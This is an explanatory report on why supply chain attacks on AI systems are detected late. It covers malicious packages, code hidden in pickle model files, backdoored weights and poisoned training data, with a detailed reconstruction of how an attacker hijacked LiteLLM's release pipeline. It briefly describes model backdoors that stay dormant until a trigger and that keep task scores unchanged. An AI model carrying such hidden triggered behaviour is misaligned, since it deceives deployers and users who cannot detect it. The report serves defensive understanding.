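# Why supply chain attacks on AI systems are caught late, and who is responsible for catching them

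## What an AI supply chain is and what catching an attack in time means

A software supply chain is the set of components, tools and services used to build a program and deliver it to users. AI systems have longer chains than ordinary software because theirs also include trained models and the data used to train them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the chain from the first collection of training data to the finished system's answer to a user.

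A supply chain attack reaches its victims through a component they get from someone else. One corrupted component reaches everyone who installs it, so the attacker does not have to break into each victim's network. In the best-known case, in 2020, Russian hackers put malicious code into an update of Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organizations received it. AI systems are open to the same kind of attack and give attackers some new places to hide it.

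### A company chatbot and its parts

An insurance company building a chatbot to answer customers' questions might write some of the code and take the rest from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. An engineer types one command, and a program fetches a package from a registry, along with every other package that package depends on. PyPI is the main registry for Python, the language used for most AI work. Hugging Face is the main registry for models and datasets.

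To see how much code arrives this way, Cesarano and Monperrus chose 48 open-source projects that together cover every stage of an AI system. The projects directly need 4,664 packages, and the total rises to 11,508 when the packages those need are included. For every line of code in the 48 projects, nearly four more come from packages that nobody at the insurance company chose.

The chatbot also needs a language model. Training one from scratch is far too expensive for an insurer, so the engineers download one. The download is mainly a set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine the model's behavior. The engineers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, so that it handles insurance questions well. Here the dataset is a collection of customer conversations, part of which may come from the company's own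 records and part from a public collection.

The engineers pack the chatbot's code, packages and supporting system software into a container image so that it runs the same way on every computer. They usually start from an image that someone else has published and inherit whatever is in it. For harder questions, the chatbot may also call a hosted service, a larger model that another company runs on its own machines. The insurer sends text and gets text back, but never holds the model file. If the provider replaces the model, the insurer may have no way to return to the old one.

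A release pipeline is a series of automated steps that builds, tests and publishes each new version of the chatbot. Many package maintainers have their own pipelines. Because pipelines run unattended, they need tokens, which are secret strings that let a program act with a person's or service's authority. Anyone with the right PyPI token can publish a new version of a package. An attacker who takes over a pipeline can therefore publish malicious code with a valid signature, because the legitimate build system produced the code.

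Components also spread further than their makers can easily track. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces one small sentiment-classification model. Scanners had flagged it because its file format can run code, which is a risk but not proof of an attack. The model had more than 655,000 downloads. The researchers found 449 code repositories that referred to it, 24 models fine-tuned from it and 82 public applications that used it. Five of the repositories shipped it inside container images meant for production.

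### The parties along the chain

Maintainers are the people authorized to change and publish an open-source component, and many are volunteers. Registries distribute what maintainers upload. Hugging Face is a company, while PyPI belongs to a nonprofit, the Python Software Foundation. PyPI receives roughly 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Model developers train models and either release the weights or sell access to a hosted service.

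Security firms and university researchers search the registries for malicious components, often without a request from the registry or the maintainer. Downstream developers build products from other people's components, and deployers put the products into use. The insurance company does both. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot is only a deployer, and may never learn which packages it contains. Public authorities, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issue warnings and guidance, and some write or enforce rules.

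Each party has only part of the information. A registry's operators can count downloads but do not know what happened on the machines that made them. A deployer may notice a chatbot behaving strangely but not know which of several thousand components is the cause.

### Four things an attacker can corrupt

An attacker can tamper with package code, code inside a model file, the behavior stored in a model's weights, or training data. Each kind of tampering leaves different evidence, so a check that works well on one can be useless on another.

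People and programs can read package code, compare it with the previous version and watch what it does on a test machine. Malicious packages also tend to act early, which gives defenders something to observe, such as a network connection that installation doesn't require. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a detection tool that found 219 malicious packages on PyPI, all of which the registry confirmed and removed. About 94% of the malicious packages attacked during installation, and another 4% attacked when a program first loaded the package.

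**Code inside a model file.** Many models are distributed as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and Python runs those instructions as it reads the file. A pickle file can therefore run code on the victim's computer when someone loads the model, as the security firm ReversingLabs explains. The evidence of an attack is similar to that for packages, with suspicious instructions in the file and suspicious activity on the machine that opens it.

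Sometimes there are cruder signs, such as a file that is far too small. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a system that runs models in isolation and records what they make the operating system do. It caught a Hugging Face repository for a supposed model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. The file contained a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker issue commands on the victim's machine. Attackers can also leave the model file alone and put malicious code in an ordinary script beside it.

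Some newer formats, such as safetensors, store only a model's numerical weights, which prevents attacks that hide code in pickle files. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that safetensors does not address malicious behavior in the model itself. The weights can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen signal is present, and an inspector will find no suspicious line of code in them.

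Cesarano and Monperrus see the basic difference between code and trained weights as that a reader can work out what code does from its contents but cannot tell from weights how the model will behave. Investigators also cannot check a model by retraining it, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. They can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm that they have an exact copy of what the developer published, but the hash does not show how the developer, or someone inside the developer's systems, produced it. Ordinary performance figures are little help. In the experiments of *Malice in Agentland* (2025), AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) succeeded at their tasks as often with a backdoor as without one.

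Planted or altered examples remain in the training data, where a person could in principle read them, but they are hard to find among thousands or even billions of others, and each may look harmless. After training, their influence is in the model's weights, and a deployer who has only the finished model may have no access to the examples.

Tracing bad data forward to the models it has affected is also hard. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Nobody had described this as an attack, but the response required tracing the affected models, as it would after an attack. The Observatory recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano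 and Monperrus, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could automatically produce a list of those models.

### What "in time" means

A statement that defenders caught an attack "within hours" means little unless we know when those hours started and ended. An attack through a component usually involves six events, but their order can vary. With luck, someone raises the alarm before anyone has installed the component.

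| Moment | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The malicious component becomes available | The attacker, sometimes with a stolen token |
| First installation | A victim installs or loads it | A downstream developer, often through an automated pipeline |
| First alarm | Someone reports it as malicious | A user, researcher or security firm |
| Quarantine | New downloads stop | The registry |
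| Notice to users | People who already have it find out | The registry, the maintainer or a public authority |
| Clean-up | Victims remove it, replace stolen secrets and rebuild affected systems | Each downstream developer and deployer |

The detection lag is the time from publication to the first alarm. The exposure window is the time when people can download the component from its registry, so it normally runs from publication to quarantine.

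In an early 2026 attack on telnyx, a Python package for phone and messaging services, the first report arrived 1 hour and 45 minutes after the malicious release went up, according to PyPI. Reports from a pool of trusted reporters automatically triggered a quarantine 1 hour and 57 minutes later. These two intervals add up to an exposure window of 3 hours and 42 minutes, which is short for a registry that takes in hundreds of new projects a day.

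But the malware ran on installation, collecting credentials and files and sending them to the attacker's server. If the insurance company's pipeline had fetched the new version ten minutes after publication, the first alarm would have come 95 minutes after the theft, and quarantine more than three and a half hours after it. The same response would have been in time for a second company whose pipeline ran the following morning, even if that company did nothing itself.

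Quarantine also doesn't stop attackers from using secrets they have already stolen. The owner of a stolen token can cancel it, but first has to know about the theft. PyPI warns that its ordinary tokens are long-lived, so an attacker can keep one and use it much later. Attackers also use stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of other packages, which steal more tokens, so an incomplete cleanup after one attack may make another possible. The telnyx release and the LiteLLM release of March 2026 both followed the exposure of a token through another compromised tool.

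Blocking a package at one registry also does not necessarily block copies elsewhere. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in the major mirrors of PyPI, which are servers that copy the registry. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that 74 repositories behind malicious modules for the programming language Go had disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub by June, but a public download service still delivered the modules in July.

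An attack is caught in time for a particular user if it is caught before the component does the harm the attacker planned. For malicious package code, that often means before the package is installed. For code in a model file, it usually means before the file is loaded, although some malicious code runs only when the model does. Poisoned data is best caught before training, because deleting the examples afterwards does not change the model. A backdoor in the weights may do nothing until someone supplies the trigger, so an alarm months after the download could come before any damage or long after it.

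### Hours, months and no dependable figure

The known cases suggest that defenders catch attacks on popular packages within hours, that some malicious model files stay up for months, and that nobody has a dependable figure for how long attacks on weights or training data go undetected. All three claims need testing.

Malicious packages seem to be caught much sooner when they are popular. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites the engineer William Woodruff, who examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had windows of opportunity shorter than a week. A little-used package can last far longer. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads, or fewer than a thousand a month. Detection within hours is therefore typical of attacks on packages that many people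 are watching, but not of malicious packages in general.

The evidence of long delays is weaker for model files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports that two malicious models went unnoticed for more than eight months, an estimate based on screenshots of repositories that no longer exist. ReversingLabs found the models and reported them on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours, so almost all of the delay was detection lag. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like tests of a technique than a campaign against real users, though both contained working reverse shells.

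Other malicious model files have been found much sooner. On May 7, 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, as it reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The repository was then among the most popular on the site, with more than 200,000 downloads in the previous day, though HiddenLayer thought that count was probably inflated. The firm advised anyone who had run the repository's scripts on a Windows machine to assume the system was compromised.

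Ali and Case come closest to a systematic measurement of detection delays. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, 6 hours to 23 days after upload. These figures are weak evidence about typical delays because they depend on when the scan reached each file, and a study of uploads from a six-week period could not have found a delay of eight months. Most of the 41 were also demonstrations with no recorded downloads, and the researchers class only two as real-world malware.

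In September 2026, 29 of the 41 were still on Hugging Face. A registry might reasonably tolerate a harmless demonstration, but one of the 29 was real malware that collected information about the victim's machine and sent it out. Hugging Face's own scanning had already flagged it by the time the researchers ran their scan, but it remained available, so the exposure window stayed open after detection.

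Even rough estimates of detection lag are hard to find for attacks on weights and training data. Calculating a lag requires knowing when the compromised model or data was published and when someone discovered the attack. The best-studied backdoors have no such dates because researchers planted them in their own models, as in *Malice in Agentland*, and knew about them from the start. These experiments can measure whether a test finds a backdoor, but not how long one would survive in a public model that nobody suspected. The scarcity of confirmed cases could mean that these attacks are rare or that defenders are not finding them. The figures for packages and model files have the same uncertainty to a lesser degree, since they only include attacks that someone eventually caught.

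## Finding every component and tracing how a compromise spreads

When news of a malicious component breaks, each company has to find out whether it has that component, and where. A company with a complete list of its systems' components can look this up. Without one, engineers have to search code, servers and old container images one by one, perhaps while an attacker is already using stolen passwords.

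The insurance company needs to trace its chatbot back to everything that went into it. If Hugging Face found a bad model, it would need to find everything people have made from that model. Cesarano and Monperrus call the ability to do both traceability, and conclude that current AI systems lack it.

### Where components hide

Packages are the easiest components to list, because the program that fetches them works out which other packages each one needs. It can record the exact version of every package in a lockfile, including packages nobody asked for by name. But some code still goes unlisted. Cesarano and Monperrus's count of 11,508 packages excludes the indirect dependencies of parts written in C and C++, which they did not try to trace. Their map of the chain also omits dependencies that appear only when a program runs, such as graphics-card drivers.

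The contents of container images are harder to list. Developers build images in layers, each of which may add packages from several registries, and no single file declares everything in the finished image. Many companies start from images published by the chipmaker Nvidia, and when Nvidia updates one, the change reaches both the training jobs and the finished products built on it.

People often change models before passing them on, and the changed file has its own hash, so a search for the original's hash will not find it. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Some fine-tuning methods save only the changes, in a small file called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact base model used in its training. Developers also quantize models, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. They merge models by combining the weights of several into one, and they distill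 a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. Searching by name is little better, because a fine-tuned model usually gets a new name and a quantized copy often keeps the original's.

Whether a compromise spreads to derived models depends on the type of attack. Code hidden in a pickle file can reach anyone who loads the model to fine-tune it, but saving the fine-tuned model normally writes a new file without the hidden code, so investigators mainly need to find the machines that loaded the original file. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and may leave a backdoor in them intact. To trace a backdoor, investigators therefore need to find every model descended from the original, including any made by merging it or its descendants with other models.

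Some people use a model without having a copy of it. Hugging Face hosts web applications called Spaces, many of which let visitors try a model in their browser. Visitors don't download the model, so an inventory of their computers would not include it, even though it processes whatever they type. An inventory of the insurer's computers would also leave out the larger hosted model that its chatbot uses for harder questions.

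The chain also extends beyond the model. Before answering a customer, the chatbot might look up passages in the company's policy documents. For this, engineers split the documents into passages, use a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and store the numbers in a searchable index. The index works only with the model that produced it, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no dependency file records this requirement. If someone updates the second model without rebuilding the index, the chatbot keeps running but its answers get worse. An inventory that listed only packages and the main model would miss the index, the second model and the documents.

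All of this depends on shared infrastructure, such as the software that runs containers and collects logs. This infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the 48 projects themselves. A compromise there can affect data collection, training and the finished product at once.

### Following 16,977 flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues measured how far risky models had spread by each of these routes. They started with a list from Protect AI, a security firm whose scans Hugging Face displays on its site. In January 2026 the list contained 16,977 models. Protect AI flags files that can run code when someone loads them, suspicious changes to a model's structure that could act as a backdoor, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

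Scanners often flag a file only because it uses an unsafe format. The flagged model with the most references in public code is a tiny one that Hugging Face published for testing software. The study therefore shows how far a malicious model could spread, but provides little evidence of how far any real attack has spread.

The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each model and downloaded every file that contained it. They checked whether the matching repositories also published software packages. To find derivatives, they read Hugging Face's base_model field, where uploaders can name a model's parent. They also searched the code of Hugging Face Spaces.

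| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 models |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 1,239 Spaces |

About 22% of the flagged models appear somewhere in public code, but a mention does not prove that a program loads the model, and many mentions are in tests. When the researchers kept only Python files that were not tests, 817 of the 5,040 repositories remained. The search missed private code, model names that a program assembles as it runs, and derivatives whose makers left the parent field blank. The researchers think their figures are probably a lower bound. That is convincing for derivatives but less so for code, because the count includes many references that may never lead to a download.

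They then looked at how developers used the models, using 1,156 files from the 817 repositories. They replaced each model's name with the same placeholder and converted the code into graphs that show how a value moves through a program. They used an algorithm to search the graphs for recurring patterns, and had 195 after removing redundant ones. In some patterns, the model's name goes straight into a loading function. In others, the name first passes through a variable or a function the developer wrote, or the program loads the model only under some condition.

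None of the patterns included checking where the model came from or comparing its hash with a known value. The conditions dealt with practical matters, such as which model to load or whether a saved copy already existed. A method that looks for recurring patterns would miss the occasional project that does check, but it would probably have found such checks if they were common.

The same files contained 554 places where the program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its warning, and the conditions for the problem were present in 553 of them. In 272 places, the developer had used a loading function that had no safeguard against code hidden in the file. In another 261, a safeguard was available but the developer had omitted it or switched it off. The researchers read the programs without running them, so they don't know how many of these places would cause harm.

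### From a warning label to other people's products

Excluding test models, the flagged model used most widely in code is lxyuan/distilbert-student, the small sentiment classifier described earlier. Anyone can see the warning about its pickle file in the scan results on Hugging Face, but the warning does not appear in the 449 GitHub repositories where the model's name occurs 594 times.

One of those repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office work. Its Hugging Face plugin uses the model, and the project publishes container images from the same code. An administrator who installs Activepieces from an image may never have heard of the model or visited the page with the warning.

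The 24 models fine-tuned from the classifier have 11,925 downloads in total. Only four have moved to the safer safetensors format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so the lack of a warning on their pages is not evidence that they are safe. Several that had been scanned showed warnings of their own.

Some of the 82 Spaces that use the classifier load it directly on Hugging Face's own servers. If the file contained malicious code, that code could run on those servers, which also serve the public.

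If someone found that the classifier was malicious, Hugging Face could take down the original, but it would have no ready list of the people to warn. Nguyen and colleagues had to combine several searches to see the whole spread. They suggest that the standard download function alert a developer, or ask for approval, before fetching a flagged model. They also want machine-readable records of vulnerable models, so that a warning about one model could reach the models derived from it.

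### What a bill of materials records

A bill of materials lists a system's components in a form that software can search. The two widely used formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the document in July 2026 with partner agencies from several countries.

The 2021 US guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) required them to list only top-level dependencies, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* explains. CISA's replacement asks for every component at any depth, a hash for each one, and a new list for each release. If information is missing, the list's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. A company with a complete list can conclude that it is safe from a vulnerable component that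 isn't on the list, but the same conclusion could be a serious mistake if the list is incomplete.

This baseline covers AI software but has no special fields for models or datasets, and it lets authors leave out non-code files. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA said in 2023 that such lists should include AI models and their data. CISA now refers readers to guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cybersecurity agencies, for the details.

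The group divides the information into seven clusters: the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. For the insurance chatbot, the model entry would give the model's name, version, producer and hash, and identify the model it was fine-tuned from. The dataset entry would identify the customer conversations used in fine-tuning and their source. Other entries would cover the packages and outside services the chatbot calls.

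The G7 guidance is voluntary, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a general software list for many products. Some of the information may also be hard to supply. Allan Friedman led CISA's work on these lists until July 2025. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, he welcomed many of the clusters but said that many are hard to measure, or even to define consistently across organizations.

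Both formats have some fields for AI, and developers have worked on adding more. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists a proposal to record fine-tuning lineage and later modifications in SPDX. But *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few developers use the formats for AI so far, and attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools and confusion between competing standards.

A bill of materials can also be wrong. A digital signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but an author can sign an incomplete list. CISA's baseline includes a field for the signature but does not cover full verification of a list's accuracy, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026).

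### Missing parents and unrecorded training data

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest measurement of how complete these lists could be. The study used a free tool from the security nonprofit OWASP to generate a CycloneDX list for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Because the models' makers had not published these lists, the study measures how much a tool can gather from public pages, but not how many developers publish a list of their own.

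The average list scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. Even those scores overstate completeness, because 20 of the points are for basic fields that every list had, such as the format's name and a serial number. Nearly every list also had text in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description, and the rest had placeholder text. Only 39% of the lists named any dataset.

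Some of the gaps may come from the tool, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how it extracts information may have affected the results. Seven fields about the model, including its intended use and how it was trained, were empty in all 97,940 lists. It is hard to believe that no developer had written about these subjects, and a person reading the pages would probably have found more. But someone responding to an attack would not have time to read thousands of pages, so information that software cannot extract would be of limited use to them.

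Missing parent records make tracing especially difficult. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that the base_model field is optional and unverified, and cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent to document. But a search that relies on this field, as the one for the 419 derivatives did, could still miss a large part of a model's family.

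Records of training data are even less complete. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried to trace chains from datasets through models to applications to study licensing. They started with models that had at least one "like" on Hugging Face and added those models' declared ancestors, for a total of 152,246. They could connect only 39,942 of these, about 26%, to a training dataset, even counting datasets declared only by an ancestor. They could not identify the dataset behind nearly a fifth of the dataset names they collected. If someone found that a public dataset was poisoned, most of these models would not appear in a search for models trained on it, even if they had been.

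Researchers can recover some of the missing parents. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 cases in which the correct parent was known but the base_model field had been removed. In 54.3% of them, the text of the model's page still named the parent. The rate is probably lower for models whose makers never filled in the field, since they may not have mentioned a parent anywhere.

Another approach is to compare models' weights to see whether the models are related. The modelDNA tool compares samples of a model's weights with a database of known models, and it needs only about 100 to 300 megabytes of data for a model with seven billion weights. Its developers consider a false match worse than a missed one, so the lack of a match is weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Methods that rebuild model family trees from published records have more trouble, and they become unreliable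 when someone has merged several models, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026).

These methods look for parent models and do not recover a list of training data. Because nobody can repeat a training run exactly, Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of where a model came from. *AIBoMGen* presents a tool that creates a signed bill of materials during training, but most mainstream training platforms have no comparable way to verify which data or code a training run used.

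Better tools would not close every gap. A developer may have licensed data under terms that forbid disclosure, may regard its training methods as trade secrets, or may worry that disclosure will invite lawsuits. CISA's rule about marking withheld information applies only to the fields in its baseline. None of those fields covers training data, so a bill of materials could meet the baseline without mentioning a dataset. If a warning came out about a poisoned dataset, the insurance company could not use that bill of materials to check whether its chatbot was trained on that dataset, and would have to ask the developer.

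## Checking who published a component

Once the insurance company has a list of its components, it can check whether each one came from the expected publisher. It can compare hashes, verify digital signatures, read provenance records and favor packages whose maintainers use Trusted Publishing. These checks provide evidence of a component's origin, but they don't show that its contents are safe. In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used AI package, through the project's own release pipeline, which had most of these protections.

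### What each check proves

A matching hash shows that a download is an exact copy of the expected file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

The expected hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can probably also replace the hash listed beside it. A lockfile can help because it can record the hash when engineers first choose a version, and the installer can then refuse any file that differs. But if that version was malicious from the start, the lockfile contains the hash of a malicious file. After LiteLLM was attacked in March 2026, its *Security Update* (2026) listed SHA-256 hashes for all the releases the project had audited. Users with a matching hash knew they had one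 of the audited files, but they had to rely on the audit for any confidence that the file was safe.

A digital signature links a file to the holder of a key. The publisher has two mathematically related keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anyone can have. A program uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but that person may not be the key's rightful owner. Users also need a way to find out whose key it is.

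Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, ties signatures to accounts that people already have. After a developer or release pipeline logs in, for example through GitHub, Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes. It also records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived private key for an attacker to steal, but someone who takes over the account or the pipeline can still get a valid signature.

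A provenance record is a statement signed by the service that built a file. It lists the source repository, the exact version of the source code, the pipeline that ran and the hash of the result. If an attacker builds a malicious package on a laptop and uploads it with a stolen token, the package won't have this record. A record is useful only to someone who knows what it should contain. An engineer who doesn't know which repository a package normally comes from won't notice if the record lists a different one.

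Trusted Publishing controls who can upload a package. Without it, a pipeline usually needs a long-lived PyPI token, which an attacker can steal and use from anywhere. To use Trusted Publishing, a maintainer first registers a GitHub repository and pipeline with PyPI. Each time the pipeline runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of the pipeline's identity, which the pipeline sends to PyPI. If the signature is valid and the details match the registration, PyPI issues an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

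This check proves that an upload came from the registered pipeline, and it would have blocked the March attack on LiteLLM, in which the attacker used a stolen PyPI token. It does not stop an attacker who compromises a developer's account if that account can change the pipeline or the code that goes into it, because PyPI accepts whatever the registered pipeline produces. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), which describes how Mozilla.ai publishes LiteLLM's competitor any-llm, overstates the protection. It reports that none of any-llm's maintainers has a PyPI token and concludes that an attacker who compromises a developer's account cannot publish a malicious package.

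### How an attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. The insurance company might use it to send its chatbot's harder questions to a hosted model. Many companies run LiteLLM as a shared server that stores their keys to OpenAI, Amazon and other providers. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that an attacker who breaks into that server can get all the keys at once.

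The project had strengthened its release process after the March attack. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, reports that releases went through a private repository and Trusted Publishing, that the pipeline signed container images, and that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

The most complete account of the October attack is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), written with LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen. The attack began on May 27, when someone at the company mistakenly put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose changes to code. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified which exposed keys to revoke, but nobody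 revoked the master key.

On October 10, more than four months later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The agents needed only a token with narrow permissions to submit their changes. But the team had given the platform a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, which gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub also treated the token as having passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require a second proof of identity for sensitive changes.

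The attacker used the owner's access to run code in LiteLLM's repositories that collected other secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). On October 13 someone registered litellm.dev, which resembles the project's real web address, litellm.ai. The malware later sent stolen data to litellm.dev.

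LiteLLM's release process normally required one authorized engineer to start a release and the account tied to the office laptop to approve it. The attacker could not have completed the approval step with the stolen tokens alone. In the week of the attack, the team relaxed this rule to ship bug fixes more often. Any engineer could then start a release and any other could approve it, and the attacker had the tokens of two engineers.

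The attacker first tried to get a change to the release pipeline through the normal approval process, and failed. They then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the change. The pipeline now took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike repository the attacker controlled, instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The pipeline built the attacker's code, signed the container images and published everything as LiteLLM 1.107.0.

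The relaxed rule made the attack easier, but the attack would probably have succeeded without it. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule, and thinks they chose the engineers' tokens to leave less conspicuous traces in the logs. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, at least half an hour before the release, the attacker switched off the pipeline's protection, which was itself conspicuous, and altered the pipeline. But it was the middle of the night in California, and nobody at LiteLLM stepped in.

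Early reports give a different origin for the stolen tokens. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, for example, describes LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker found the tokens in an internal server's logs. LiteLLM replaced that theory on October 23, when it published the account of the exposed master key.

### From upload to removal

The malicious version reached three public registries within about seven minutes. They removed it at different times.

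| Registry | Available from (UTC, October 21) | Removed | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub Container Registry | 11:46 | 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the PyPI package. PyTorchKR cautions that this is not the number of infected machines, because it includes downloads by mirrors and by automated systems that keep copies. One machine can also download a package many times. But the figure does not cover the container images.

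The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys to AI services. It ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. When that article appeared on October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

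How soon anyone noticed is less certain. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms identified the attack within six minutes of publication, but it doesn't name the firms or give a source for the figure. Security firms do scan new releases automatically, so six minutes is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The earliest report with a name and a time came from Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, at 12:06 UTC, 26 minutes after the upload. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), one of the first detailed analyses, came out at 13:41, after PyPI had blocked the package.

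Even with a scanner that flagged the release within six minutes, other people could have kept downloading it until someone with the power to remove it found out and acted. Upwind posted its findings on LiteLLM's GitHub page, where the project's staff could see them, but 12:06 UTC was just after 5 a.m. in California. Wang writes that the company became aware of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC and began removing it immediately. The PyPI quarantine came more than 20 minutes later.

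PyPI explained after the telnyx attack that reports from enough trusted reporters can trigger a quarantine automatically, without waiting for a maintainer. It is unclear when PyPI received its first report about version 1.107.0, so we don't know how much of the delay came from slow reporting and how much from PyPI's own process. The images on Docker Hub stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the employees who had access to its account there.

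Container image tags added to the exposure. These are labels, such as "latest", that publishers attach to an image in a registry and move when a new version comes out. During the attack, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious image, so a company that requested "main-stable" could have received it without choosing version 1.107.0. A company that identified its image by hash would have kept getting the old one.

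### What the checks would have shown

If the insurance company had checked version 1.107.0 before using it, most of the results would have been reassuring.

| Check | Result for version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| Hash | The download matched the file in the registry, which was malicious |
| Signature on the container image | Valid, because LiteLLM's pipeline had signed it |
| Trusted Publishing | PyPI accepted the upload from the registered pipeline |
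| Build record for the container image | Listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source |
| Comparison with the public source code | The package contained files that were not in the source |

The build record was accurate and contained the clearest sign of the attack, but a person could easily overlook it because the two repository names differ by one hyphen. A program that compared each release's source repository with the previous release's would have caught this attack. It would not catch every attack of the same kind, because someone with an owner's token could put malicious code in a branch of the real repository. The record would then list the right repository and an unfamiliar version of the code.

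The public source code at the version 1.107.0 tag was clean, so a researcher who read only that would have missed the attacker's additions to the package. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that no public version of the code contained them. The security firm GMO Flatt Security also found three files in the package that were missing from the source, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026).

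This comparison does not require trusting the release pipeline, so it is valuable after an attack like this one, but it also produces false alarms. Singh compared the files in the package's source archive with the project's history and found that they came mostly from a later version than the tagged one, with edits to five files. Four of the five edits also appear in legitimate LiteLLM releases. Only the fifth, a single added line, was malicious. A tool that flagged every difference would have flagged those earlier releases too, and engineers might have stopped reading its alerts.

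### Lookalike, abandoned and invented names

An attacker doesn't need to break into a publisher's account if they can persuade people to download from an impostor account. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release on Hugging Face. The attacker used the account name Open-OSS, named the repository "privacy-filter" and copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word. The repository gained more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

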